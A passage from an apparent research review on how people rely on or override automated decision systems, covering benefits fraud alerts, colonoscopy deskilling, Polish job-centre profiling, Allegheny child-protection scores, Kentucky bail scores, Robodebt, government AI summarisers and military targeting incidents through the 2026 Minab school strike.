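| About 9% to 22% | She learns that it is better | She learns that it is worse |
| Above about 22% | She learns that it is better | She may wrongly come to trust it |

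People may therefore overrule a system often without disliking machines, as ESMT Berlin's summary of the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, emphasises. The officer in the first row starts with no prejudice against the system. A manager's advice to be more open-minded would have little effect on her, because each new batch of false alarms would undo it.

The result depends on her failure to allow for what she can't see. If she knew that 1% of claims were fraudulent, she could work out that the better system should produce 585 alerts in 10,000 claims, 15% of them true, while the worse one should produce 1,050, 6% of them true. She could then soon tell which system she had by counting its alerts. Few officers have such figures or keep such a count, so the mistake is plausible, but a mathematical model can't show how many people make it. An agency could also remove the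 cause of the mistake by investigating some of the claims she would otherwise leave alone.

### Does skill fade?

An officer who leaves rent calculations to the system for a year may find them harder to do herself. If so, she would be worse at spotting the system's mistakes and coping when it breaks down. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

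Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

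A loss of six points is large, since it means six fewer patients in every 100 had an adenoma found. But Budzyń and colleagues studied existing records and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Sánchez objects that the patients may have differed between the two periods, that the season may have mattered, and that detection may have been falling for other reasons. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully.

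We should also weigh any loss against what AI adds when doctors use it. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If gains of that size and the Polish loss were both real, a clinic would have a higher overall detection rate than without AI if it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of its examinations. However, some studies of everyday practice have found no gain for experienced doctors, in which case nothing would offset the loss.

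Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers recorded the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national register uses this measure because it doesn't require laboratory results.

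| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor performed each examination. This was because the doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed few of the examinations in the last phase.

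In the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues measured examinations without AI while the same doctors were still using it for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues took the AI away first. The results could both be right if, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, doctors get used to waiting for the marks on the screen and lose the habit once the marks are gone. They cite an earlier study which found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when they used AI.

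The Norwegian study also can't rule out a substantial loss. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that detection without AI held up over three years at their centre, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that the same problem affects that result.

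Training with AI might even improve later work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later examinations. They compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily have affected the outcome. Still, it is reasonable to expect a beginner to learn from a system that points out what she has overlooked. Experienced doctors have less to learn from such a system, and they could lose more skill by using it.

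These studies don't establish how automation would affect a benefits officer's skill. The AI in them points to a spot on a screen, and the doctor still examines it. A system that calculates a claimant's rent support and displays only the result would give the officer much less practice, so her skill might fade faster.

### How the effects combine

Reduced monitoring makes it harder for the officer to discover that she should monitor more. Suppose her system is 97% accurate until a change in the housing rules lowers its accuracy to 92%. If she fully checks 21 randomly chosen claims a day and catches 60% of their errors, she finds about two errors a week before the change and five a week after it. She should notice the increase within a few weeks. If she has cut down to three checks a day, she finds one error every 19 working days before the change and one every seven after it. She could put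 the increase down to chance for months, while the system makes nearly five errors a day.

Losing skill can then make it sensible for her to stop checking. With a 95% accurate system, a check prevents 3 units of harm if she catches 60% of errors, which is worth the 2.4 units of effort it takes. If lack of practice reduces her catch rate to 45%, a check prevents only 2.25 units, which is less than the effort. She then checks even less and gets even less practice. The fall to 45% is illustrative, and nobody has measured such a cycle in an office. If the system instead teaches her what to look for, her checks would become more worthwhile.

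Frequent false alarms may protect the officer from complacency if distrust of the system leads her to read the files herself. She then keeps her skills and may catch errors that a more trusting colleague would miss. But with 60 claims to decide, she may just close the alerts. Suppose that in the fraud example she closes 60% of the alerts unread and pays those claims. She then pays 54 of the 90 flagged frauds without examining them. She also pays the ten frauds that the system missed, because she still relies on the absence of an alert as a sign that a claim is sound.

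She also gets no feedback on the alerts she closes. A fraudulent claim she has paid looks just like an honest one, so each dismissal seems right, much as each harmless pause of the Therac-25 seemed to justify pressing P. A visible failure could interrupt the habit. If a newspaper reported that the agency had paid a gang of fraudsters, she would probably read her alerts more carefully for a while and regain some practice. A wrongful refusal that nobody appeals would not have this effect.

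## Caseworkers and officials using risk scores and recommendations

Public agencies often record both a system's recommendation and the official's decision, so researchers can study reliance in real cases. They have found both high and low reliance. Polish job centres changed fewer than one in a hundred automated classifications. Workers at an American child-protection hotline rejected about a third of their system's most serious warnings. Judges in Kentucky followed their risk scores for a while, then gradually returned to their old habits.

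### Clerks who almost never changed the result

In 2014 Poland's public employment service began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 2% to 5% of people went into the first profile, for those likely to find work soon. About two-thirds went into the second, which received most of the help. Around 30% went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them.

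The software scored the answers to 24 questions, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Eight answers, including the person's age, education and time out of work, came from existing records. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview, and could then accept the proposed profile or change it. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from interviewees, who might otherwise give false answers to get more help. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

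Counsellors had very little time, with 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. Interviews that December lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office allowed about seven minutes, the same time the benefits officer would have for each claim if she divided her day equally.

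To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that it was recording the change, which the ministry could see. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one.

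Counsellors had clear reasons for so rarely changing a profile. If writing a justification took five minutes, it would double the length of an average interview. The counsellor would do the extra work, while any benefit would go to the unemployed person. She would also be taking a personal risk, because she could be held responsible for a change that turned out badly, whereas she could blame the software for a bad profile she had accepted.

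Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the profiling system failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had misapplied a psychometric model (a method for measuring traits through questionnaires) and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. We can't tell from these faults how many people got the wrong profile, but they make it very unlikely that counsellors overrode so few profiles because nearly all of them were right.

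In an official evaluation, 44% of Polish job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) suggests that people under a heavy mental load may rely too much on a system even when they don't trust it. The Polish case fits that explanation, though fear of supervisors could have produced the same reliance without a heavy workload.

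The 0.58% figure also understates how much the counsellors influenced the profiles, because they decided how to record people's answers. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work, and the 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor said that she recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" if she thought the missing address put employers off, and as a lack of job-seeking skills if she thought the problem was hygiene. When people said they would commute for three hours a day if the pay was good enough, counsellors had to decide whether that meant yes or no. They also skipped some questions because they thought they already knew the answers.

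Some counsellors went further and made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. A counsellor who knows which answers lead to which profile can do this without an override. She enters answers that make the software propose the profile she wants, then accepts it, so she does not have to write a justification and the ministry sees no change. An agency that makes overrides difficult may therefore get fewer of them without reducing counsellors' discretion, and it may also get worse data.

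AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer's result was effectively final in many places, while staff elsewhere treated it as one part of a wider assessment and sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limits of individual workers, and adds the influence of policy, organisation, professional standards and technology.

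In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the system used. That ruling did not depend on whether counsellors checked the profiles. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after criticism from campaigners, auditors and the human rights commissioner.

### A hotline where some of the scores were wrong

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania receives about 15,000 calls a year, or some 41 a day, about possible child abuse or neglect. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the county's call workers can't send every call for investigation, and an investigation burdens the family, but a child may die if they overlook a real danger.

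Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) point out that workers on such hotlines often decide without visiting the family or speaking to them. Government databases may hold a lot of information about the children and adults involved, but a worker can hardly use all of it systematically on every call.

In August 2016 the county began showing workers a risk score from 1 to 20 based on those databases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the two models behind the score. One estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other estimates the chance of a further call about the child. The worker sees the highest score that any child in the case receives from either model. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, but the worker can still close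 the call if a supervisor approves.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so the software was calculating scores from incomplete family histories. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been, then looked at what workers had done in 11,802 cases from 2015 to 2017 where the worker had a real choice.

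The workers had clearly paid attention to the tool, because they sent different calls for investigation after its introduction. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71%. The share of all calls they sent stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for.

They did not follow the scores blindly either:

| Calls after the tool's introduction | Share sent for investigation |
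|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was right or too high | about 30% |

Workers rejected 34% of the mandatory labels, although they needed a supervisor's approval each time. They rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, so they must have rejected less than 34% of the correct ones.

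Workers were even better at noticing danger when the score was too low. Calls that should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The workers' suspicions were often justified. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

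When the displayed score was too high, workers were about as likely to investigate as they were for other calls with the same displayed score, except in the highest band. They therefore avoided many errors of omission but fewer errors of commission, perhaps because they feared missing an endangered child more than troubling a family unnecessarily. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received wrong sentencing recommendations because of human error. The judges tended to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences and to discount ones that were too harsh. People may be quicker to catch the errors they most want to avoid, which could explain both patterns.

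The call workers could catch errors because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it helped that the workers had time to inspect those records and had learned to interpret them before the scores were introduced. The researchers ask whether people who joined later would do as well. If workers lose this skill or never develop it, the county's protection against wrong scores could weaken as experienced workers leave.

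The tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of the facts behind each score might have shown workers the missing history, but they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues based these explanations on their analysis and on conversations with county staff, and did not test them separately.

In the Allegheny results, a score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the same model would have given with the right data. These errors were unusually easy to correct because the missing facts were available on another screen. If the model instead exaggerated the danger in families with many past contacts with public services, a worker who opened the records would see those contacts, and the score would look reasonable. The Allegheny results don't show how well workers would catch that kind of mistake.

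Some investigations of mistakenly labelled calls were still worthwhile. Many of those calls may have had correct scores that were fairly high, and the county investigated about 45% of all calls. Across the hotline, the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% before the tool to 56% afterwards. We would expect this drop if workers were choosing calls better, but without a similar county that had no tool, we can't be sure that the tool was responsible.

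### Judges who returned to old habits

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. One common condition is money bail, and defendants who can't pay it stay in jail. Many courts give judges a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider such a score and to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Judges usually made the first decision by telephone soon after the arrest, using information from a court officer. They therefore had little time, but they could easily disagree with the score, and judges have much less to fear from supervisors than Polish counsellors do.

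*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines more than a million criminal cases from the state. The law changed how judges set bail, but releases before trial increased only slightly, and both effects faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial rose along with releases. Research elsewhere has also disappointed supporters of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues report a consensus that this is largely because judges vary widely in how far they comply.

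As in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the judges saw only some of the outcomes. If a judge sets bail that a defendant can't pay, she never learns whether he would have returned to court, so nearly all the mistakes she sees are releases, even if the scores are good. This could explain the drift in Kentucky, but so could the effort of breaking a habit, and Stevenson's results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

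Officials can also depart from a score deliberately. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

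Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may agree entirely with the prediction, so it would be misleading to call that algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about the hotline, where risk is only one consideration and staff are not supposed to follow the score every time.

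### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow a system selectively. Kazim and Tomlinson summarise a study of Kentucky by Albright (2019), who found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose harsher conditions for black defendants than for similar white ones. She traced the difference to two causes: judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often, and individual judges departed from them more often for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white ones.

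The difference between counties could produce a racial gap even if no judge treated black and white defendants differently. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 defendants for whom the system recommends release without bail. In the first, 900 are white and 100 are black, and judges follow 80% of recommendations for both groups. In the second, 500 are white and 500 are black, and judges follow 50% for both. Across the two counties, 970 of 1,400 white defendants are released without bail, or 69%, compared with 330 of 600 black defendants, or 55%. Persuading individual judges to be more even-handed would not close that gap, though it would address the other cause Albright identifies.

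Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, use the term *selective adherence* to describe people being more inclined to follow advice that matches a stereotype. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands with a total of 2,854 participants, who imagined that they sat on a school board deciding which teachers' contracts to renew. For each teacher, participants saw a written evaluation and a conflicting numerical prediction of future performance. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

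In the first two experiments, it made no significant difference whether participants were told the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The second experiment also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest prediction. Participants were more likely to act on the low prediction if the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name than a traditionally Dutch one, and the supposed source of the advice again made little difference.

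In the third experiment, the participants were civil servants. They were less likely to follow advice from the algorithm than from the human expert, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after heavy news coverage of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that selected benefit claimants for scrutiny partly by nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more wary of algorithms and more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in their work and training. Selective adherence therefore appeared in one of the two experiments that tested for it.

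Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no general automation bias, but they tested for something narrower than the term usually means. Their test would not count someone as biased who trusted both the algorithm and the human expert far too much. The participants also made only a few imaginary decisions with an unfamiliar system, while the benefits officer uses hers all day and has to do more work whenever she disagrees with it. Kazim and Tomlinson think automation bias could still arise among officials who are used to a system and have not lived through a scandal.

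Selective adherence can make decisions unfair even when the software's errors fall equally on different groups. Suppose a benefits system wrongly recommends refusing 50 claimants from a minority and 50 from the majority. An officer catches 30 of the errors about the majority but only 10 of those about the minority. Her agency would see that she had corrected 40% of the wrongful refusals, and tests of the software would show that it treated both groups equally. Yet 40 people from the minority would be wrongly refused benefits, compared with 20 from the majority. To notice this, the agency would have to compare overrides by group and know which recommendations were wrong.

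Overrides don't always widen such gaps. After the tool arrived in Allegheny, workers sent a slightly smaller share of calls about black children for investigation and a slightly larger share of calls about white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the way workers followed the mandatory labels added to racial disparities. They also found no link between investigating these calls and poverty in the child's neighbourhood.

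### A scheme that removed the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, largely removed officials from the process, whereas Poland's counsellors could change a profile. The government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. Officials used to look into discrepancies, for example by asking an employer for payroll details. Under Robodebt, software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt, unless the recipient could show that it was wrong.

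Averaging a year's income across fortnights goes badly wrong for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The software would attribute $1,000 to every fortnight and so find $13,000 of undeclared income in the months when she earned nothing. Anyone who looked at the date of her last payslip would see the mistake. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

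The scheme saved officials time by making recipients do the work of the old checks. Many had to find payslips from years earlier, and recipients knew less about the rules than the officials did.

### Assistants that summarise and search

Agencies have begun to use language models, which can summarise a file or answer a policy question instead of producing a score. *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight* (Tuite, 2026) describes public employment services moving towards them. Two British evaluations from 2025 give some idea of the benefits, mostly in time saved.

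In *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, the Home Office reported on two tools for caseworkers who decide asylum claims. One summarised the applicant's interview and saved an estimated 23 minutes per case. The other found and summarised policy information about the applicant's country, and saved an estimated 37 minutes. The Home Office removed 9% of the interview summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

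In an ordinary office, nobody would remove those summaries for the caseworker, and at that rate she would meet about one in every 11 cases. A missing reference is easy to see, but she would find an omission only by reading the transcript, which would take up much of the 23 minutes. The estimate of time saved doesn't show whether caseworkers went back to the transcript or reached the right decision.

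The Government Digital Service's trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant was much larger, with 20,000 civil servants. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day on tasks such as drafting documents and summarising meetings. These estimates may be wrong, and a quicker briefing leaves a minister worse off if it omits a key objection. To measure the effect on quality, an evaluator could plant known omissions in some summaries and count how many officials notice them, or have experts judge finished briefings without telling them which ones involved the assistant.

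### What goes with more overrides?

The three cases in which officials used scores in real decisions differed in several ways that might explain how often they departed from them:

| | Polish job centres | Allegheny hotline | Kentucky courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which profile an unemployed person gets | Whether to investigate a call | Whether to release a defendant without money bail |
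| Time | About 5 minutes per interview | Enough to look up records | Usually a short telephone call |
| Other evidence | The person's answers | The call and the family's full records | Information from a court officer |
| Cost of an override | A typed justification, which the ministry could see | A supervisor's approval | A stated reason |
| Result | 0.58% of profiles changed | 34% of mandatory labels rejected | Practice changed at first, then drifted back |

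People overrode scores and recommendations most often where they had independent evidence or considerable freedom to disagree, and least often where they were rushed and afraid of the consequences. The economic models predict this pattern. An official with good evidence finds more errors for the same effort, and one who must justify an override in writing needs a stronger reason to disagree.

Time pressure alone is a weaker explanation for reliance on these tools. Kentucky's judges were also in a hurry, but they had long experience of setting bail without a score and could quickly fall back on it. People in a hurry may rely on whatever takes the least effort, which was the software's answer for Polish counsellors but may have been habit for the judges.

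Overriding a recommendation may also be harder when nobody else shares the blame. Poland and Allegheny both made workers do something extra to override, and Allegheny's requirement looks at least as demanding, since the worker had to persuade a supervisor. But once the supervisor agreed, the worker was no longer solely responsible for closing the call. The Polish counsellor wrote her justification alone, for officials who might read it only if something went wrong.

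The percentages are not comparable. Poland's figure covers every profile, including the routine ones, whereas Allegheny's 34% covers only the most serious warnings. A hotline score of 12 comes with no specific recommendation for a worker to override. The agencies' interests also differed. When a worker in Allegheny closed a call labelled mandatory, the county avoided an investigation it might not have had the staff for. A Polish counsellor who moved someone out of the third profile gave her job centre another person to help.

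The comparison can't establish what causes overrides, because workload, evidence, justification and sanctions all varied together across the cases, along with the country, the profession and the quality of the system. With only three cases, several explanations could fit equally well. The cases are also unlikely to be typical, since researchers heard about the Polish system through a public controversy and about the Allegheny fault because the county chose to disclose it.

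Comparisons within one agency would be more informative. In Allegheny, calls with a removal score of 17 are probably much like calls with a score of 18, except that those scoring 18 carry the mandatory label and need a supervisor's approval to close. If workers closed far fewer calls at 18 than at 17, the label and the approval rule together would probably be the reason. The county would also have to learn what happened to the families whose calls it closed to find out whether this made children safer.

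## Commanders and analysts using targeting and intelligence support

A missile strike on the wrong building cannot be undone. Military staff who use software to identify aircraft, propose targets or summarise intelligence may have only minutes for each decision and hundreds of decisions to make in a day. They also work in secrecy, which can keep evidence from the people best placed to spot a mistake.

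Time pressure makes checking riskier, since a crew that spends a minute verifying an aircraft has a minute less to respond to it. But it doesn't always make people rely more on the machine. Shaw and Nave's participants didn't consult their chatbot more often under time pressure, and Kentucky's judges, who were also in a hurry, gradually returned to their own habits. A large volume of cases increases reliance more predictably, because it leaves less time for each one.

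Secrecy limits what people can check. Readers of an intelligence report may see its conclusion but not the intercepted messages behind it, because few of them are cleared to read them. Two offices may hold different facts about the same building in systems that don't connect. Mistakes are also harder to learn from than in benefits decisions, where a claimant who loses her benefits can appeal. A headquarters may first hear from the enemy that it struck the wrong building, and it has reason to disbelieve the enemy.

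### A cruiser and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and missiles by radar. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

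According to the US Navy's investigation, the Aegis system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending, and one of them linked it to a military code. They were expecting an attack and had about seven minutes between the plane's take-off and their decision to fire. Unlike a caseworker who reads a recommendation and overrides it, the Vincennes crew misread or misreported correct data, so "algorithm aversion" describes only part of what went wrong.

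During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews made the opposite mistake. On 23 March the software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system wrongly reported a ballistic missile. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries had operated largely automatically and that their operators had learned to trust the software.

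The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile and recognised all nine real missiles, it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones. Roughly three alarms in ten would then be false.

The benefits officer makes the same calculation about fraud alerts, but she can put an alert aside and return to it later. A Patriot crew that waits may die if the missile is real. Firing could therefore be sensible given the odds, even though it would sometimes kill friendly airmen. An instruction to be more sceptical would not have helped the crew much unless they could also tell friend from enemy within that minute.

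Advice to trust the system more might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made the Patriot shootdowns more likely. In all three incidents, people acted on the more threatening interpretation, which contradicted the system's data in 1988 and matched its classification in 2003. Allegheny's call workers showed a similar tendency when they caught more of the scores that were too low than of those that were too high. But three disasters can't show how often crews judge correctly, because a crew that rightly holds its fire is rarely investigated.

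### Friend or enemy: a survey experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice about an aircraft. The samples were representative in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but included only city-dwellers in China and Russia.

Participants had to judge whether a plane belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training for the task, while others read that the testing and training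 were still under way. Chance determined whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance. Over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the findings about more knowledgeable people depend heavily on self-reported experience and familiarity.

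In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
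|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to match wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all these trials, including those with correct advice, where nobody could have followed a wrong recommendation. The last row comes from a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues fitted only to trials with wrong advice. In this model, the cadets were still less than half as likely as the public to follow the wrong advice, but both groups followed it at about twice the headline rates.

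Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion. The numbers don't support their conclusion that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which makes about 1,580 trials with advice. The total of 1,592 is close to that, so it must include people who already agreed with the advice. Someone who identified the plane correctly and then heard the AI confirm it had no reason to switch, but would count as having rejected the advice. If half the advice was right, the 718 supposed rejections would be about 90% of the correct advice the public received. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

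The result for wrong advice is sounder. The gap between the cadets and the public remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. That adjustment matters because the cadets were better at the task, with 77% of practice answers right against the public's 52%. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from anyone who might know better. The cadets probably also began with more correct answers that wrong advice could change, which makes their low rate more impressive.

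Cadets also paid more attention than the public to evidence of quality. Across the experiment, they switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

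Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, although they say they can't prove it. But the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became much more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying a plane doesn't require technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. That may be true, but the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They were all at an American academy, had chosen a military career, and had volunteered for the survey for a small course bonus. Fewer than half of those invited completed it.

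The cadets took about 12 minutes and usually faced no consequence for a wrong answer. They also formed their own view before seeing the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a proposed target starts with the proposal. The experiment tested only errors of commission, because participants could reconsider only after receiving a recommendation. Errors of omission became important in the 2026 war with Iran.

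### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The American military's main targeting system in that war was the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes how the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude helps it rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

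Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier report that, with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. That comparison covers speed and staffing, but not how often the targets were wrong. Military Times reports that, in the Defense Department's own data, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets on his front line because the rest are camouflaged.

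A person who must confirm every object can gain from a system that is right 60% of the time, if it finds things she would not have had time to look for. Supporters of such systems also argue that faster support leaves more time for judgement. Suppose an officer spends an hour on each proposed target, 45 minutes gathering the evidence and 15 thinking about it. If software gathers the evidence in five minutes, she can spend 55 minutes thinking and still finish in an hour. She could ask whether the images are recent, who else uses the building and whether the strike is worth the risk. Delay is also dangerous, since a missile launcher she identifies today may have moved or fired by tomorrow.

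Her commander could also ask her to handle three times as many targets. She would then spend 20 minutes on each, including the same 15 minutes for thought as before, and all the time saved would go to handling more targets. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, gave figures that suggest a similar shift toward volume in an interview with GZERO Media (2026). The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson said that commanders formally make the final call, but the work before it now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check that work.

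A hypothetical sum shows how little time high volume can leave. Suppose a headquarters must review 1,000 targets in a day and has 20 reviewers, each on a 12-hour shift:

- time available: 20 × 720 minutes = 14,400 minutes;
- time per target with one reader: 14,400 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes;
- time per reader if three people must read each file: 14.4 ÷ 3 = 4.8 minutes.

These figures assume reviewers spend no time on meals, meetings or disagreements. At 5,000 targets a day, a single reader would have just under three minutes per target. If three people had to read each file, each would have less than one minute. To give each of 1,000 targets an hour with one reader, the headquarters would need 84 reviewers, or 250 if three people each spent an hour on every file.

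The calculation doesn't describe the Iran campaign, in which American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, because planners may have studied many fixed sites for months or years beforehand. Long preparation helps only if someone checks the site again before the strike, because a building's use can change in the meantime.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, while UN and Iranian officials had earlier reported at least 168. Most of the dead were children.

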